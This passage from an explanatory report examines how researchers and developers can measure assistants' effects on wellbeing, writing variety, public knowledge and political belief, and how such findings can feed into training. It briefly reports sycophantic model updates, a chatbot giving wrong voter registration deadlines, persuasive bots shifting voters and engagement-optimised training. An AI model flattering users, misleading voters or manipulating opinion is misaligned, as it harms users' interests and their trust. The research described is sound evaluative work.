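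Luettgau, Kirk and Ibrahim, each with colleagues, also found in trials that more pleasant or more personal chats did not improve average wellbeing over a few weeks. Their studies are not fully independent, because they share some authors or institutions and recruited from the same online platform. They also compared chats with other chats, so they do not show that using an assistant leaves wellbeing unchanged.

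The benefits of personalisation are less consistent. Luettgau and colleagues found a small gain in wellbeing when the chatbot had people's details, but Kirk and colleagues found none from a month of chatbot memory. None of these trials has replicated the comparison of voice with text or the fall in social satisfaction.

The trials disagree about whether personal conversations make people dependent. Fang and colleagues found slightly less emotional dependence after personal prompts than after free conversation. Kirk and colleagues found that reliance was 8.6 points higher among people who discussed emotional matters than among those who debated policy. The disagreement may arise partly because Kirk and colleagues measured reliance by asking whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and whether they had acted on its advice or used its information. Someone who spent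 the week talking about a divorce has far more reason to say yes than someone who debated rail fares, even if neither would miss the chatbot.

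## Can usage data show that an assistant caused a change in its users?

Usage records cover far more people than these trials did, and for longer. But people choose how much they use an assistant, and adding a survey only partly solves that problem. Anthropic had usage data, questionnaires and interviews for its December 2026 panel study, but the results still have several possible explanations.

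### The panel of Claude users

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) matched people's survey answers with their use of Claude. The Turkish outlet A News reports that 2,192 users answered in March and 624 of them answered again in September. The survey covered life satisfaction and three psychological needs: a person's sense of their capabilities, their self-knowledge and their relationships. El Comercio's *El impacto de la IA en nuestro bienestar no depende del tiempo* traces these needs to self-determination theory, a psychological account of what people need in order to do well. The survey also measured whether people used AI intentionally or out of habit.

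About 70% of respondents said their lives were going well or very well, which is close to the results of American and global surveys that used somewhat different questions. Most (86%) called their AI use a deliberate choice, and 69% said they could easily go a day without it, but 38% said they sometimes turned to it out of habit.

In *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026), the amount of use had almost no relationship with wellbeing, whether measured in minutes, days, conversations or time since joining. Intentional use correlated with self-knowledge (0.36), relationships (0.29), capabilities (0.21) and life satisfaction (0.17). Squaring these correlations shows that intentional use accounts for about 13% of the variation between people in self-knowledge and 3% in life satisfaction.

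Of the four scores, only capabilities changed significantly between the surveys. Among people who answered both, its average fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. It fell by 0.27 points among those aged 18 to 24. According to Infobae, the drop was smaller in each older group, and among people 35 and older it could have been due to chance.

### Which way the influence runs

Anthropic's researchers say their study can't settle the direction of cause. A News quotes them as writing that "we can't say whether well-being shapes AI use, AI use shapes well-being", or whether something else shapes both.

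Wellbeing may lead to intentional use rather than result from it. Someone who sleeps well and keeps up with her work may open Claude with a task in mind, while someone who is miserable may open it at one in the morning without a particular purpose. Anthropic makes a similar point about skills in a statement that El Comercio quotes, saying that people who already feel capable may make better use of AI.

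The lack of correlation between wellbeing and amount of use is just as ambiguous, because the effect of using Claude can cancel out differences in how satisfied users were to begin with. Suppose lonely users start with a life satisfaction of 3.0 and talk to Claude for ten hours a week, while contented users start at 3.5 and talk to it for five. If every weekly hour adds 0.1 points, both groups end up at 4.0. An analyst would find no relationship between hours and satisfaction, even though Claude had helped everyone. Harm can be hidden in the same way. If the heavier users start at 4.5, the lighter users start at 4.0 and every weekly hour takes away 0.1 points, both groups end up at 3.5.

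Faisal mentions a Harvard-led study from January 2026 in which daily AI users were 30% more likely to have moderate depression. Depression could make people use AI more, so the correlation doesn't establish that AI use causes harm. The panel has the same weakness, so it can't rule out harm.

Age is an obvious common cause of intentional use and wellbeing in the panel. Infobae reports that the average score for intentional use rose from 3.54 among 18- to 24-year-olds to 4.50 among people aged 65 or over, and younger participants also reported lower wellbeing. So intentional use and wellbeing would be correlated across the whole panel even if intentional use had no effect on wellbeing at any age. Comparing people of the same age removes this problem, but it doesn't account for causes the survey didn't measure, such as hating one's job.

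The questions also overlap. A person who says "I use AI deliberately" is already claiming some self-knowledge, so it isn't surprising that this correlation was the strongest.

Following the same people over time helps somewhat, because their upbringing and most of their personality stay the same over six months and so are unlikely to explain a change. Anthropic found that people who increased their use of Claude felt slightly more capable, if anything, though the result was not statistically significant under its strictest correction. But later events, such as a promotion, could still affect both how much people use Claude and how capable they feel.

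### Who joined and who stayed

The participants were paid volunteers who already used Claude, so the panel left out anyone who had stopped using it because it made them anxious. This affects correlations as well as averages. If heavy users who are struggling tend not to volunteer, the heavy users in the panel will look healthy, and a real link between heavy use and low wellbeing can be missing from the data.

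The panel then lost 72% of its members. The 4.21 and 4.12 come from the same 624 people, so the fall can't be a result of different people answering in September. It may still be a poor estimate for the original panel. If the scores of the 1,568 people who left had not changed, the average fall for the whole panel would be about 0.03 points. If their scores had all fallen by 0.27, like those of the young adults who stayed, it would be 0.22.

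Dropout also weakens Anthropic's finding that changes in use did not explain the fall. Diario TI notes that people who cut down on Claude dropped out more often, so the September data are especially likely to be missing people who felt their skills slipping, gave up Claude and then recovered.

### What the questions measured

Anthropic wrote its own survey questions. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, said it would have been "fairly easy to employ psychometrically validated measures", according to Faisal. Researchers validate a questionnaire by checking, for example, whether people give similar answers a week apart and whether their scores agree with established measures of the same thing. Allem also doubted that the results apply to people outside the sample. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, pointed out Anthropic's conflict of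 interest but said the findings matched what he had seen.

The capabilities score shows why validation matters. The score fell most for the statement about gaining new skills and knowledge, which Anthropic interprets as a feeling of slower progress, not a loss of ability. In interviews about skills with 535 participants, 80% named a skill that was new or had improved, and 15% named one that had got worse. The share who named a skill that had got worse was 25% among 18- to 24-year-olds and 7% among people aged 45 and over.

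Yet people who reported losing a skill rated their own capabilities no lower than other people rated theirs. The researchers guess, according to HuffPost Greece, that many people now count what they can do with AI's help as part of their own capabilities. If so, the trainee bookkeeper who can no longer find errors in her accounts might still give herself a 4. Exame's *Usar o Claude faz diferença no bem-estar?* (2026) also points out that the score is not a test of skill. The panel is therefore weak evidence either way about whether young users are losing abilities.

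### September and the missing non-users

Many young people start a course or a job in September, and Anthropic says this may have contributed to their lower scores. A new student surrounded by people who know more could easily feel less capable. With one survey in March and one in September, nobody can separate a seasonal effect from a longer trend. Claude's behaviour also changed in those six months.

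Comparing Claude users with people who don't use Claude would help. If scores among 18- to 24-year-old non-users had fallen by 0.20 points over the same months, a researcher could subtract that from the 0.27-point fall among users and attribute at most 0.07 points to Claude. This method, called difference-in-differences, allows the two groups to start at different levels. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without Claude, which could easily be false if, for example, Claude users are more likely to be starting university. Anthropic is preparing a study of young adults that will include non-users.

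Researchers can avoid that assumption by randomly assigning some users to stop using AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 in their statistical model (p = 0.03), and the difference was 0.16 (p = 0.02) two weeks after people had gone back to AI. The p-values imply 95% intervals of very roughly 0.01 to 0.19 and 0.03 to 0.30, so the effect may not have grown. People on the longer break also saw more people in person and spent more time socialising.

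Most of these participants (84.4%) used AI mainly for productivity. In their written answers, they described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. An analyst who searched the transcripts for emotional conversations would miss this effect, because it comes from people making ordinary requests about spreadsheets and recipes instead of asking a colleague.

One weakness of the trial is that participants knew they were taking a break from AI and may have expected to feel better. It also measured what happens when people stop using AI, and two weeks without it might not undo any effects of two years of use. Still, the trial is much better evidence of cause than the panel's near-zero correlation. The two results are compatible, since heavy and light users could report similar relationships even if all of them would spend more time with other people without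 AI.

### How a harm rate can rise while every group improves

A developer who tracks a single harm rate over time faces a similar problem, because the mix of users changes. In this invented example, an assistant has 100,000 users in each of two years, and a grader counts those who had a harmful conversation.

| Main use | Users, year 1 | Harmed, year 1 | Users, year 2 | Harmed, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
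| Programming | 80,000 | 80 (0.10%) | 50,000 | 40 (0.08%) |
| Personal advice | 20,000 | 1,600 (8.0%) | 50,000 | 3,000 (6.0%) |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 1,680 (1.68%) | 100,000 | 3,040 (3.04%) |

The assistant became safer for programmers and for people who wanted advice, yet the overall rate nearly doubled. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The overall rate R is an average of the group rates r, weighted by each group's share w of the users:

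R = Σ w_g × r_g

Here both rates fell, but the group with the much higher rate grew from 20% to 50% of users. An analyst can remove the effect of that shift by applying the second year's rates to the first year's mix of users: 0.8 × 0.08% + 0.2 × 6.0% = 1.26%. This is lower than the first year's 1.68%, which correctly shows an improvement.

The adjusted figure is the right one for judging whether a new model behaves better. The unadjusted figure still matters to anyone planning support for users, because 1,360 more people came to harm in the second year.

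An analyst can adjust only for groups that they have thought of and can identify. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) describes a rise in risky conversations, and topic accounts for only part of it. Even within a topic, the users may have changed. For example, people who asked about relationships in late 2025 may have been more vulnerable than those who asked a year earlier.

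### Staggered releases and holdouts

Developers can avoid much of the guesswork about cause by controlling who gets a change and when. In a staggered release, some users get the new version weeks before others. If the developer picks the early users at random, the weeks in between amount to a randomised trial, with usage recorded automatically for both groups.

Companies often release a new model to paying customers first, and then have to fall back on difference-in-differences to estimate its effect. If signs of reliance rise from 10% to 13% among paying users, who have the new model, and from 6% to 8% among free users, who don't yet have it, the estimated effect is 1 point (3 − 2). This assumes that reliance among paying users would also have risen by 2 points without the new model. An analyst can check whether reliance in the two groups moved in parallel before the release, but a new work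 feature that only paying users receive in the same week would still distort the estimate.

A comparison between users who have the new version and users who don't ends when the last group gets it. OpenAI finished releasing its sycophantic GPT‑4o update in a day, which left too little time for gradual changes in users to appear.

A long-running holdout keeps a small random group of users on the old version after everyone else has moved to the new one. With 200,000 people in the holdout, the estimated rate of a harm that affects 0.15% of users has a standard error of about 0.009 percentage points, so the developer could detect a fall to 0.12% among everyone else. After a year, the comparison would reflect a year of exposure to each version.

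A holdout works only if people stay in their groups. If holdout users get tired of the older model and leave, or use the new one through a work account, the groups are no longer comparable. A holdout may be ethically acceptable for a change in tone, but a developer that has fixed how its assistant responds to suicidal users could hardly justify withholding the fix from 200,000 people to measure its effect. Like most of the randomised trials, a holdout also has no group that goes without an assistant.

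### Inviting people at random

A developer can choose at random whom to invite to use a feature, though it often can't force them to use it. Anthropic is testing a feature that lets people tell Claude how they want to use it and has Claude remember their answer. The company wants to know whether this makes people use Claude more intentionally.

Suppose it invites 10,000 random users to try the feature and leaves another 10,000 alone. Of those invited, 40% turn it on, and 10% of the others find it for themselves. Three months later, the invited group averages 4.06 on a wellbeing scale and the other group 4.03. Comparing people who turned the feature on with people who didn't would bring back the selection problem, so the analyst compares the whole groups and divides by the difference in uptake:

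effect = (4.06 − 4.03) / (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.10

The 0.10 is the average effect on people who used the feature because of the invitation. It doesn't apply to enthusiasts who would have found it anyway or to people who ignored the message. The method assumes that the invitation didn't put anyone off the feature, and that it affected wellbeing only by getting people to use it. The second assumption is doubtful here, because a message about using AI deliberately might change someone's habits even if they never open the settings.

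Estimates are also imprecise when the invitation barely raises uptake. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the 95% interval in this example runs from about 0.03 to 0.17. If the invitation had raised uptake by 3 percentage points instead of 30, the interval would be ten times as wide.

### Two sudden changes to a chatbot's personality

When a company abruptly changes a product for reasons unrelated to how its users are feeling, researchers can treat the change as a natural experiment. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes research by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues on two such changes. In February 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT‑5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than the model before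 it.

The researchers collected 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products and classified those from the 30 days before and after each update. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing this loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "suicide".

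Attributing the 25-point rise for Replika to the update assumes that negative posts would otherwise have stayed near 13%. This is fairly plausible, because the change was sudden and a regulator prompted it. A similar assumption is less plausible for ChatGPT, because OpenAI had announced GPT‑5 in advance. Some people may have been upset before the release, which would make the rise look smaller, and the publicity could have brought new people to the forum. A forum for a similar app that had not changed would be a useful control. If negative posts there had risen by 5 points in the same month, the estimated effect for Replika would fall from 25 points to 20.

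The rise also doesn't show how many users felt worse, since people decide when to post. A forum might have 1,000 posts a month, 130 of them negative. If the regular posters carry on as before but upset users add 403 negative posts, the negative share becomes 533 out of 1,403, or 38%. The update would still have caused those 403 posts, but the typical user might not have minded it. De Freitas cautions that Reddit users choose to be there and are probably heavier users than most, and that the study detected language, not clinical illness.

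The research supports the conclusion that taking away a familiar chatbot personality distressed some people. It can't show whether they had been better or worse off with the chatbot than they would have been without it, and De Freitas says that attachment to an AI is not in itself a problem. A developer that makes its assistant less flattering should therefore expect some angry posts, but can't tell from them whether the change was a mistake.

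### When users affect one another

All these comparisons assume that one person's version of the assistant doesn't affect anyone in the other group. But people share homes and offices and read the same forums. A Replika user who never missed the roleplay could still have had a bad week after reading hundreds of posts from people who did.

This kind of spillover usually makes an effect look smaller than it is. Suppose a new version lowers its own users' wellbeing by 0.5 points, and the resulting quarrels lower everyone's by another 0.2. Wellbeing then falls by 0.7 points among users with the new version and by 0.2 in the holdout. The developer measures a difference of 0.5, but a full release would leave everyone 0.7 points worse off than if the new version had never existed.

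Spillover could also affect the trial by Zhao and colleagues. When someone gives up AI and asks a neighbour for help, the neighbour gets some company too. If the neighbour were in the one-day group, both groups would become less lonely and the trial would underestimate the benefit of giving up AI. But if everyone in a town gave up AI at once, neighbours might tire of the questions, so the town-wide effect could be larger or smaller than the trial's estimate.

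One remedy is to assign whole towns, schools or companies to the same version, since most of a person's contacts will then be in the same group. This needs far more people, because those in the same town resemble one another and each additional one provides less new information. The required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of users per town and ρ is the correlation between people in the same town. With 1,000 users per town and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is about 11. The invented tram trial, which needed 25,000 people per group, would need about 275,000, or 275 towns on each version. Even then, people in different towns read the same national news and watch the same videos, and if an assistant has influenced what those contain, no town is unaffected.

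## Can conversation data show effects on what a society believes and writes?

A developer's logs contain what users asked, what the assistant replied and sometimes how users reacted, but not what users believed a month later, how they voted, what they wrote on their own or what they told other people. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that before the 2026 US midterm elections, Claude answered a test question about voting in Michigan with registration deadlines later than the real ones. A developer could find such a reply by checking its logs against the official dates, but it would need registration records to learn whether anyone missed the deadline.

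Users' messages reveal little about their opinions. In the chat collections analyzed in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5% of users' turns in political conversations. A user who asks for a summary of a tax proposal, for example, hasn't said what she thinks of it.

Effects on shared knowledge also reach people who never use the assistant. If a local reporter copies a mistake from a chat into an article with 20,000 readers, the log contains the reporter's conversation but no trace of the readers. Logs also can't show whether an assistant has made essays more alike, because that requires a comparison with essays people wrote without it, which the logs don't contain.

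### Measuring variety

In the earlier example, three hundred school-leavers asked for an opening line and each got one about a grandparent's kitchen. One way to put a number on that sameness is to turn each text into an embedding and average the distance over every pair of texts:

D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ_{i<j} (1 − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ))

Here n is the number of texts and xᵢ is the embedding of text i. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, which makes the distance 0, and it falls as they diverge. Two numbers per embedding are enough for an invented example with four writers:

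| Writer | Opening without the assistant | Opening with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grandmother's kitchen (1, 0) | Grandmother's kitchen (1, 0) |
| 2 | Father's garage (0.8, 0.6) | Father's garage (0.8, 0.6) |
| 3 | Job in a bicycle shop (0.6, 0.8) | Grandfather's kitchen (1, 0) |
| 4 | Failed chemistry experiment (0, 1) | Uncle's garage (0.8, 0.6) |

These embeddings have length 1, so the cosine of any two is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. Without the assistant, the six distances are 0.2, 0.4, 1, 0.04, 0.4 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.37. With the assistant, four pairs are 0.2 apart and the other two are 0 apart, so the mean falls to 0.13.

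Different embedding models give different distances for the same texts, so scores from separate studies are rarely comparable. These distances also don't separate similar ideas from similar wording.

Clio embeds Claude's short summaries of what users wanted. Three hundred requests for an opening line would have nearly identical summaries no matter how varied the openings were, so a developer would have to embed the replies to measure variety.

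### Stories that are better and more alike

The best-known early experiment is in Doshi and Hauser (2024), *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story and randomly gave some access to one or up to five starting ideas from GPT‑4. Another 600 people rated the stories. Access to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings, which included suitability for readers and for publication, by 9.0%.

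The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured similarity on a scale from 0 to 100 by comparing each story's embedding with the average of the others in its group. Similarity was 0.87 points higher when writers had access to one AI idea and 0.72 points higher when they had access to five. These shifts are modest, about a tenth of the range among stories written without AI. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer gains from using the ideas while readers get less varied stories.

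OpenAI could not have seen this in its logs. They would contain the ideas GPT‑4 suggested, but not the finished stories that people wrote with or without GPT‑4's help.

Later experiments suggest that the loss of variety depends on who comes up with the idea. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026), 285 students wrote a 1,000-word story alone and another the next day with ChatGPT 3.5, using one of three randomly assigned ways of working with it. Similarity to the group's average story was 0.779 when ChatGPT did everything and the student only approved the result, 0.743 when they worked together throughout, and 0.710 when the student devised and outlined the story first. Stories written alone scored 0.647, but that comparison is weaker because everyone wrote alone on the first day.

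In the preprint *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) found a similar effect with metaphors, which became more alike when AI suggested them. When people thought of their own metaphors and AI only helped to explain them, the metaphors stayed about as varied as without AI, but the explanations became more similar in style.

A transcript usually shows who supplied the idea. A developer could have a grader count the creative conversations in which the assistant did so, and treat a rising share as a warning. Checking that warning would require finished texts from people who had used the assistant and people who hadn't. Texts from simulated writers are a poor substitute. Dong and Yakura gave three models the backgrounds of their real participants and had them write in English. The best of the three, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached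 only 75% of the diversity of the people who wrote without AI. Using participants' native languages or making the models' word choices more random increased diversity. But as randomness increased, diversity levelled off below that of every human group in all but one setting, where about one word in seven was gibberish.

Other studies found more variety when AI was involved. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), AI agents joined online discussions, and the average similarity between human posts was about 0.30, compared with 0.40 in discussions without AI. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports that AI answers in a news site's search made readers' collective attention more diverse, and that readers who got them took in 14% more words of news than a control group. The results may differ because an agent that adds a new point to a discussion gives people more to respond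 to, while a suggested plot gives them something to copy. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) cautions that experiments so far have covered only a few fixed combinations of tasks, AI agents and users. None of these experiments supports a single figure for the effect of assistants on variety.

### The Lock-in Hypothesis

These experiments lasted a session or two. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose a loop that spans successive versions of a model. In this loop, a model learns opinions from its users and repeats them, and the users take the repetition as independent confirmation. The next version then learns the same opinions from more confident users. Eventually, a population could settle on a false belief that new evidence hardly shifts.

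In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people estimate an unknown quantity. The AI gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. Everyone also keeps making fresh observations. The group still locks in to a false estimate if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. But the result depends on people never realising that the AI's view partly came from them. The model also leaves out fact-checking and conversation between people, which could break the loop.

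To look for signs of this in real use, Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, with about 838,000 conversations from 167,000 users over a year. They extracted 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, from specific concepts to general ones. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. They measured variety by how far up the tree two randomly chosen concepts have to go before they meet:

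D = 1 − log(average of |T| / |T_uv|) / log |T|

|T| is the size of the whole tree and |T_uv| is the size of the smallest branch that contains both concepts. In a tree of a million concepts, D is 1 if every pair meets only at the top, 0.5 if every pair meets in a branch of 1,000, and 0 if all the concepts are identical.

The researchers then used a regression kink design to test whether the trend in D bent downwards when WildChat switched to a new version of GPT‑3.5 or GPT‑4. If D had been falling by 0.001 a month and fell by 0.004 a month after the switch, the estimated effect would be the extra 0.003 a month. The method assumes everything else that affects D changes smoothly around that date.

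On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches that could be tested. Over the longer term, variety fell among messages to GPT‑4 and rose among those to GPT‑3.5. In an analysis that followed the most active 1% of users, the effect was negative on all six versions of the measure, but it was statistically significant on only two, which did not include the main one (p = 0.07).

A new version can change who uses a chatbot and what they use it for on the same date being tested. If the new model is better at drafting sermons, for example, more messages will be about religion even if nobody's beliefs have changed. Following the same users helps account for changes in who uses the chatbot, but not for changes in what they use it for. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred and call their evidence preliminary.

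The formula is also very sensitive to repetition. Suppose 10% of the concepts in a sample are identical and the rest are unrelated. Then 1% of pairs are identical, the average inside the logarithm is about 10,000, and D drops from 1 to 0.33. A prompt that many people copy could therefore look like a narrowing of ideas. The researchers removed prompts whose opening appeared in more than 75 other conversations, but less common templates would remain.

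*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which also studied WildChat users, found that those with low and medium activity tried a wider range of tasks and subjects over time, while users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot narrowed theirs by roughly 10% to 30%. These results describe what people used the chatbots for, not what they believed, but the difference between the products is a reason not to generalise from WildChat.

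A developer could repeat the Lock-in study using only its own logs, and could improve on it by randomly choosing who gets each version first, as Qiu and colleagues suggest. But the study measures what people type to a chatbot. To show that beliefs had converged, the developer would have to survey the same users about their beliefs across several versions and link their answers to the logs.

### Traces in published text and speech

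Researchers can trace a model's influence beyond its users' chats by counting distinctive words in published text. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, studied more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 and found that certain style words abruptly became more common after language models appeared. They estimate from the size of the increase that language models were used on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts, and on 40% in some groups of papers.

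A developer could count requests to polish an abstract, but its logs don't show which versions authors published or how they used competitors' models. To look for an effect on published writing, the developer would need the published abstracts and their dates, but not the identity of any user.

Writers may paste in a model's wording without adopting it themselves. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, avoided this problem by studying unscripted speech in podcasts. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they built a comparison from other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts from 13 to 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more episodes than this comparison predicted (95% interval 22% to 63%). There was no such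 rise in sports podcasts.

Use of "delve" later declined, falling to 15% below the prediction in science and technology podcasts. The decline began around the time OpenAI made GPT‑4o free, when people had begun to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing. Other favoured words, such as "meticulous" and "boast", stayed elevated. A developer that measured only "delve" could have concluded that its influence was strong or that it had disappeared, depending on the month.

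Yakura and colleagues don't know which speakers had used ChatGPT, and some probably picked up the words from articles or other people. To test direct influence, they had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute distraction, people described new pictures with the chatbot's word 58% of the time and with the other synonym 23% of the time.

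OpenAI's logs would have shown that ChatGPT overused "delve". If the company linked each user's chats and excluded pasted text, it might also have seen the word spread to users' own messages. Seeing the change in public speech required podcast transcripts from before and after ChatGPT's release.

A loss of public knowledge can be even harder to detect from a chatbot's conversations. Activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions in public, fell after ChatGPT appeared. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar sites that ChatGPT should not have affected, to check that the fall was not a general trend. OpenAI could have seen programmers asking ChatGPT more questions and taken that as a sign of success. It would have needed activity counts from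 Stack Overflow and the comparison sites to see that fewer answers were being posted publicly. The researchers point out that future models may also lose training data as a result.

### Political and factual belief

Trials that question people before and after they use a chatbot suggest that ordinary use can leave them better informed. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports trials with 2,858 people. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, participants researched two randomly chosen political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell in both groups, and the changes were almost the same size for chatbot users as for search engine users, even when the researchers told the chatbot to be more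 persuasive.

Chatbots designed to persuade can nonetheless change people's opinions. AFP's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes experiments in which such bots shifted opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale. A month later, about half of the persuasive effect remained among participants in Britain and a third in the US. The developer's logs would contain the arguments but not how far anyone's opinion moved or how long the change lasted. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also recorded whether people signed a real petition, because effects on attitudes and behaviour don't always match.

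An accurate answer can also favour one side through what it emphasises, as in the tram example, and a test of true and false statements would miss that. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) looked for this kind of slant shortly before the 2026 midterms. The 160 participants, from five states with competitive Senate races, answered questions about their politics. They then all asked ChatGPT the same election questions through their own accounts, with its memory of them switched on and off, and two language models rated the replies for partisan slant.

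With memory on, replies moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 replies to requests for voting advice. CITP repeated the audit with 167 users a week after the election. Its *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports a similar but less certain lean of 0.08 (p = 0.07). Both sets of results are preliminary.

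OpenAI could run the same comparison of replies with and without memory, but it would have to guess each user's party from their chats or ask them, as CITP did. The audit also covers only the chatbot's replies. To find out whether a lean this small changes anyone's mind, researchers would have to randomise the memory setting for many consenting users and survey them again after several weeks. They could check the answers about turnout against public records, but because ballots are secret, they would have to rely on what people said about how they voted.

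## How can an aggregate finding change the way a model is trained?

Suppose a developer runs such surveys and finds that its assistant leaves people lonelier or less well informed. To fix this with reinforcement learning, the developer has to score individual replies, but a monthly rate is a single number for millions of replies and doesn't show which of them to reward. Developers mostly get round this assignment problem by having people work out what the assistant is doing wrong, then building something that can score a single reply for that fault.

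### Why a rate can't serve as a reward

In a simple form of reinforcement learning, training raises or lowers the probability of each reply in proportion to R − b, where R is the reply's reward and b is the average reward. Suppose 25% of an assistant's replies about relationships in May were sycophantic, and the developer gives every reply from May a reward of −0.25. The average is also −0.25, so R − b is zero for each reply and training doesn't change the model.

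The developer could instead give slightly different versions of the model to random groups of users and keep the version with the lowest rate of sycophantic replies. But each comparison yields only one result, even though the versions may differ in thousands of ways. A single reply's effect is far too small to detect. In a million replies, changing one from sycophantic to candid lowers the rate by 0.0001 percentage points, while the standard error of a 25% rate is about 0.04 points.

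The problem is milder for sycophancy than for loneliness, because a grader that can recognise sycophancy in one conversation can also score replies in training. But if users are lonelier after three months and several hundred replies, that finding doesn't show which replies to reward or penalise.

Meta faced the assignment problem with engagement when it trained the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) calls aggregate engagement "non-differentiable", meaning that nobody can calculate how a small change to the model's parameters would alter it. Meta therefore trained other models to score one reply at a time. The main one predicts which of two replies trained annotators would find more engaging. Others predict the user's next action, such as sending another message within ten minutes.

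The developer then checked each new model by measuring aggregate engagement in a seven-day trial with randomly chosen users. Seven of the eight models tested this way increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. This is good evidence that the loop can work when the outcome appears within a week and the developer can repeat the process many times. But higher engagement doesn't show that users were better off. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people found the relationship-seeking versions of Llama more engaging, but their wellbeing didn't improve.

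### Routes from a finding to training

A developer can revise the specification that its models and graders follow. In October 2025, OpenAI stated more explicitly in its Model Spec that ChatGPT should support users' relationships with other people, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to mental distress, and pay attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. A grader can check a single reply against each of these rules. A revision applies to every topic at once, but it doesn't make the relevant situations more common in training.

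If an assistant gives way mainly after users insist, training it on opening questions gives it little practice at holding firm. Synthetic scenarios can supply conversations in which users insist. Developers can also use aggregate statistics to set the mix of training examples. Nie and colleagues sampled conversations so that features such as language and length matched live traffic or a chosen target, and they capped each character's share of the sample at 3%.

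Evaluations that gate a release let a developer reject a finished model. OpenAI might have rejected its GPT‑4o update if it had tested for sycophancy. In October 2025, the company added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its baseline safety tests for future models. Because release evaluations don't score replies during training, a team whose model fails still needs one of the other routes to repair it.

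If the preference model itself favours the fault, the developer can correct its scores:

r′ = r − λs

Here r is the preference score, s is a grader's estimate of the probability that the reply is sycophantic, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a flattering reply has r = 1.0 and s = 0.9, and a candid one has r = 0.6 and s = 0.1. Without a penalty, the flattering reply scores 0.4 higher. At λ = 0.5 both score 0.55, and with any stronger penalty the candid reply scores higher. A monthly sycophancy rate suits this purpose well because it is a single number and the developer has only λ to adjust. If the rate is still too high after release, the developer can raise λ, though raising it too far would reward needless disagreement.

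The developer can also change the comparisons that the preference model learns from. Nie and colleagues filtered pairs of replies by how much they differed in length and number of emojis, so that the model would not learn to prefer answers just for being long or full of emojis.

The most ambitious route is to reward a predicted long-term effect. The developer would train a model to predict from a reply some later outcome, such as whether the user still stands by a decision after three months, and use the prediction as the reward. The prediction is a surrogate, a quantity available early that stands in for a later one. This approach could detect harms that nobody has described, because the model could learn which replies tend to come before bad outcomes.

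It is also the least proven. Nie and colleagues found users' reactions noisy even within minutes of a reply. They tried five such signals, used two to select training examples, and describe the signals' use in reinforcement learning as an open question. An outcome three months away depends on hundreds of replies and on everything else in the person's life. Confounding would also be a danger, because people in crisis often fare badly whatever an assistant tells them. A carelessly built prediction model could therefore penalise the replies they need.

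### Anthropic's study of personal guidance

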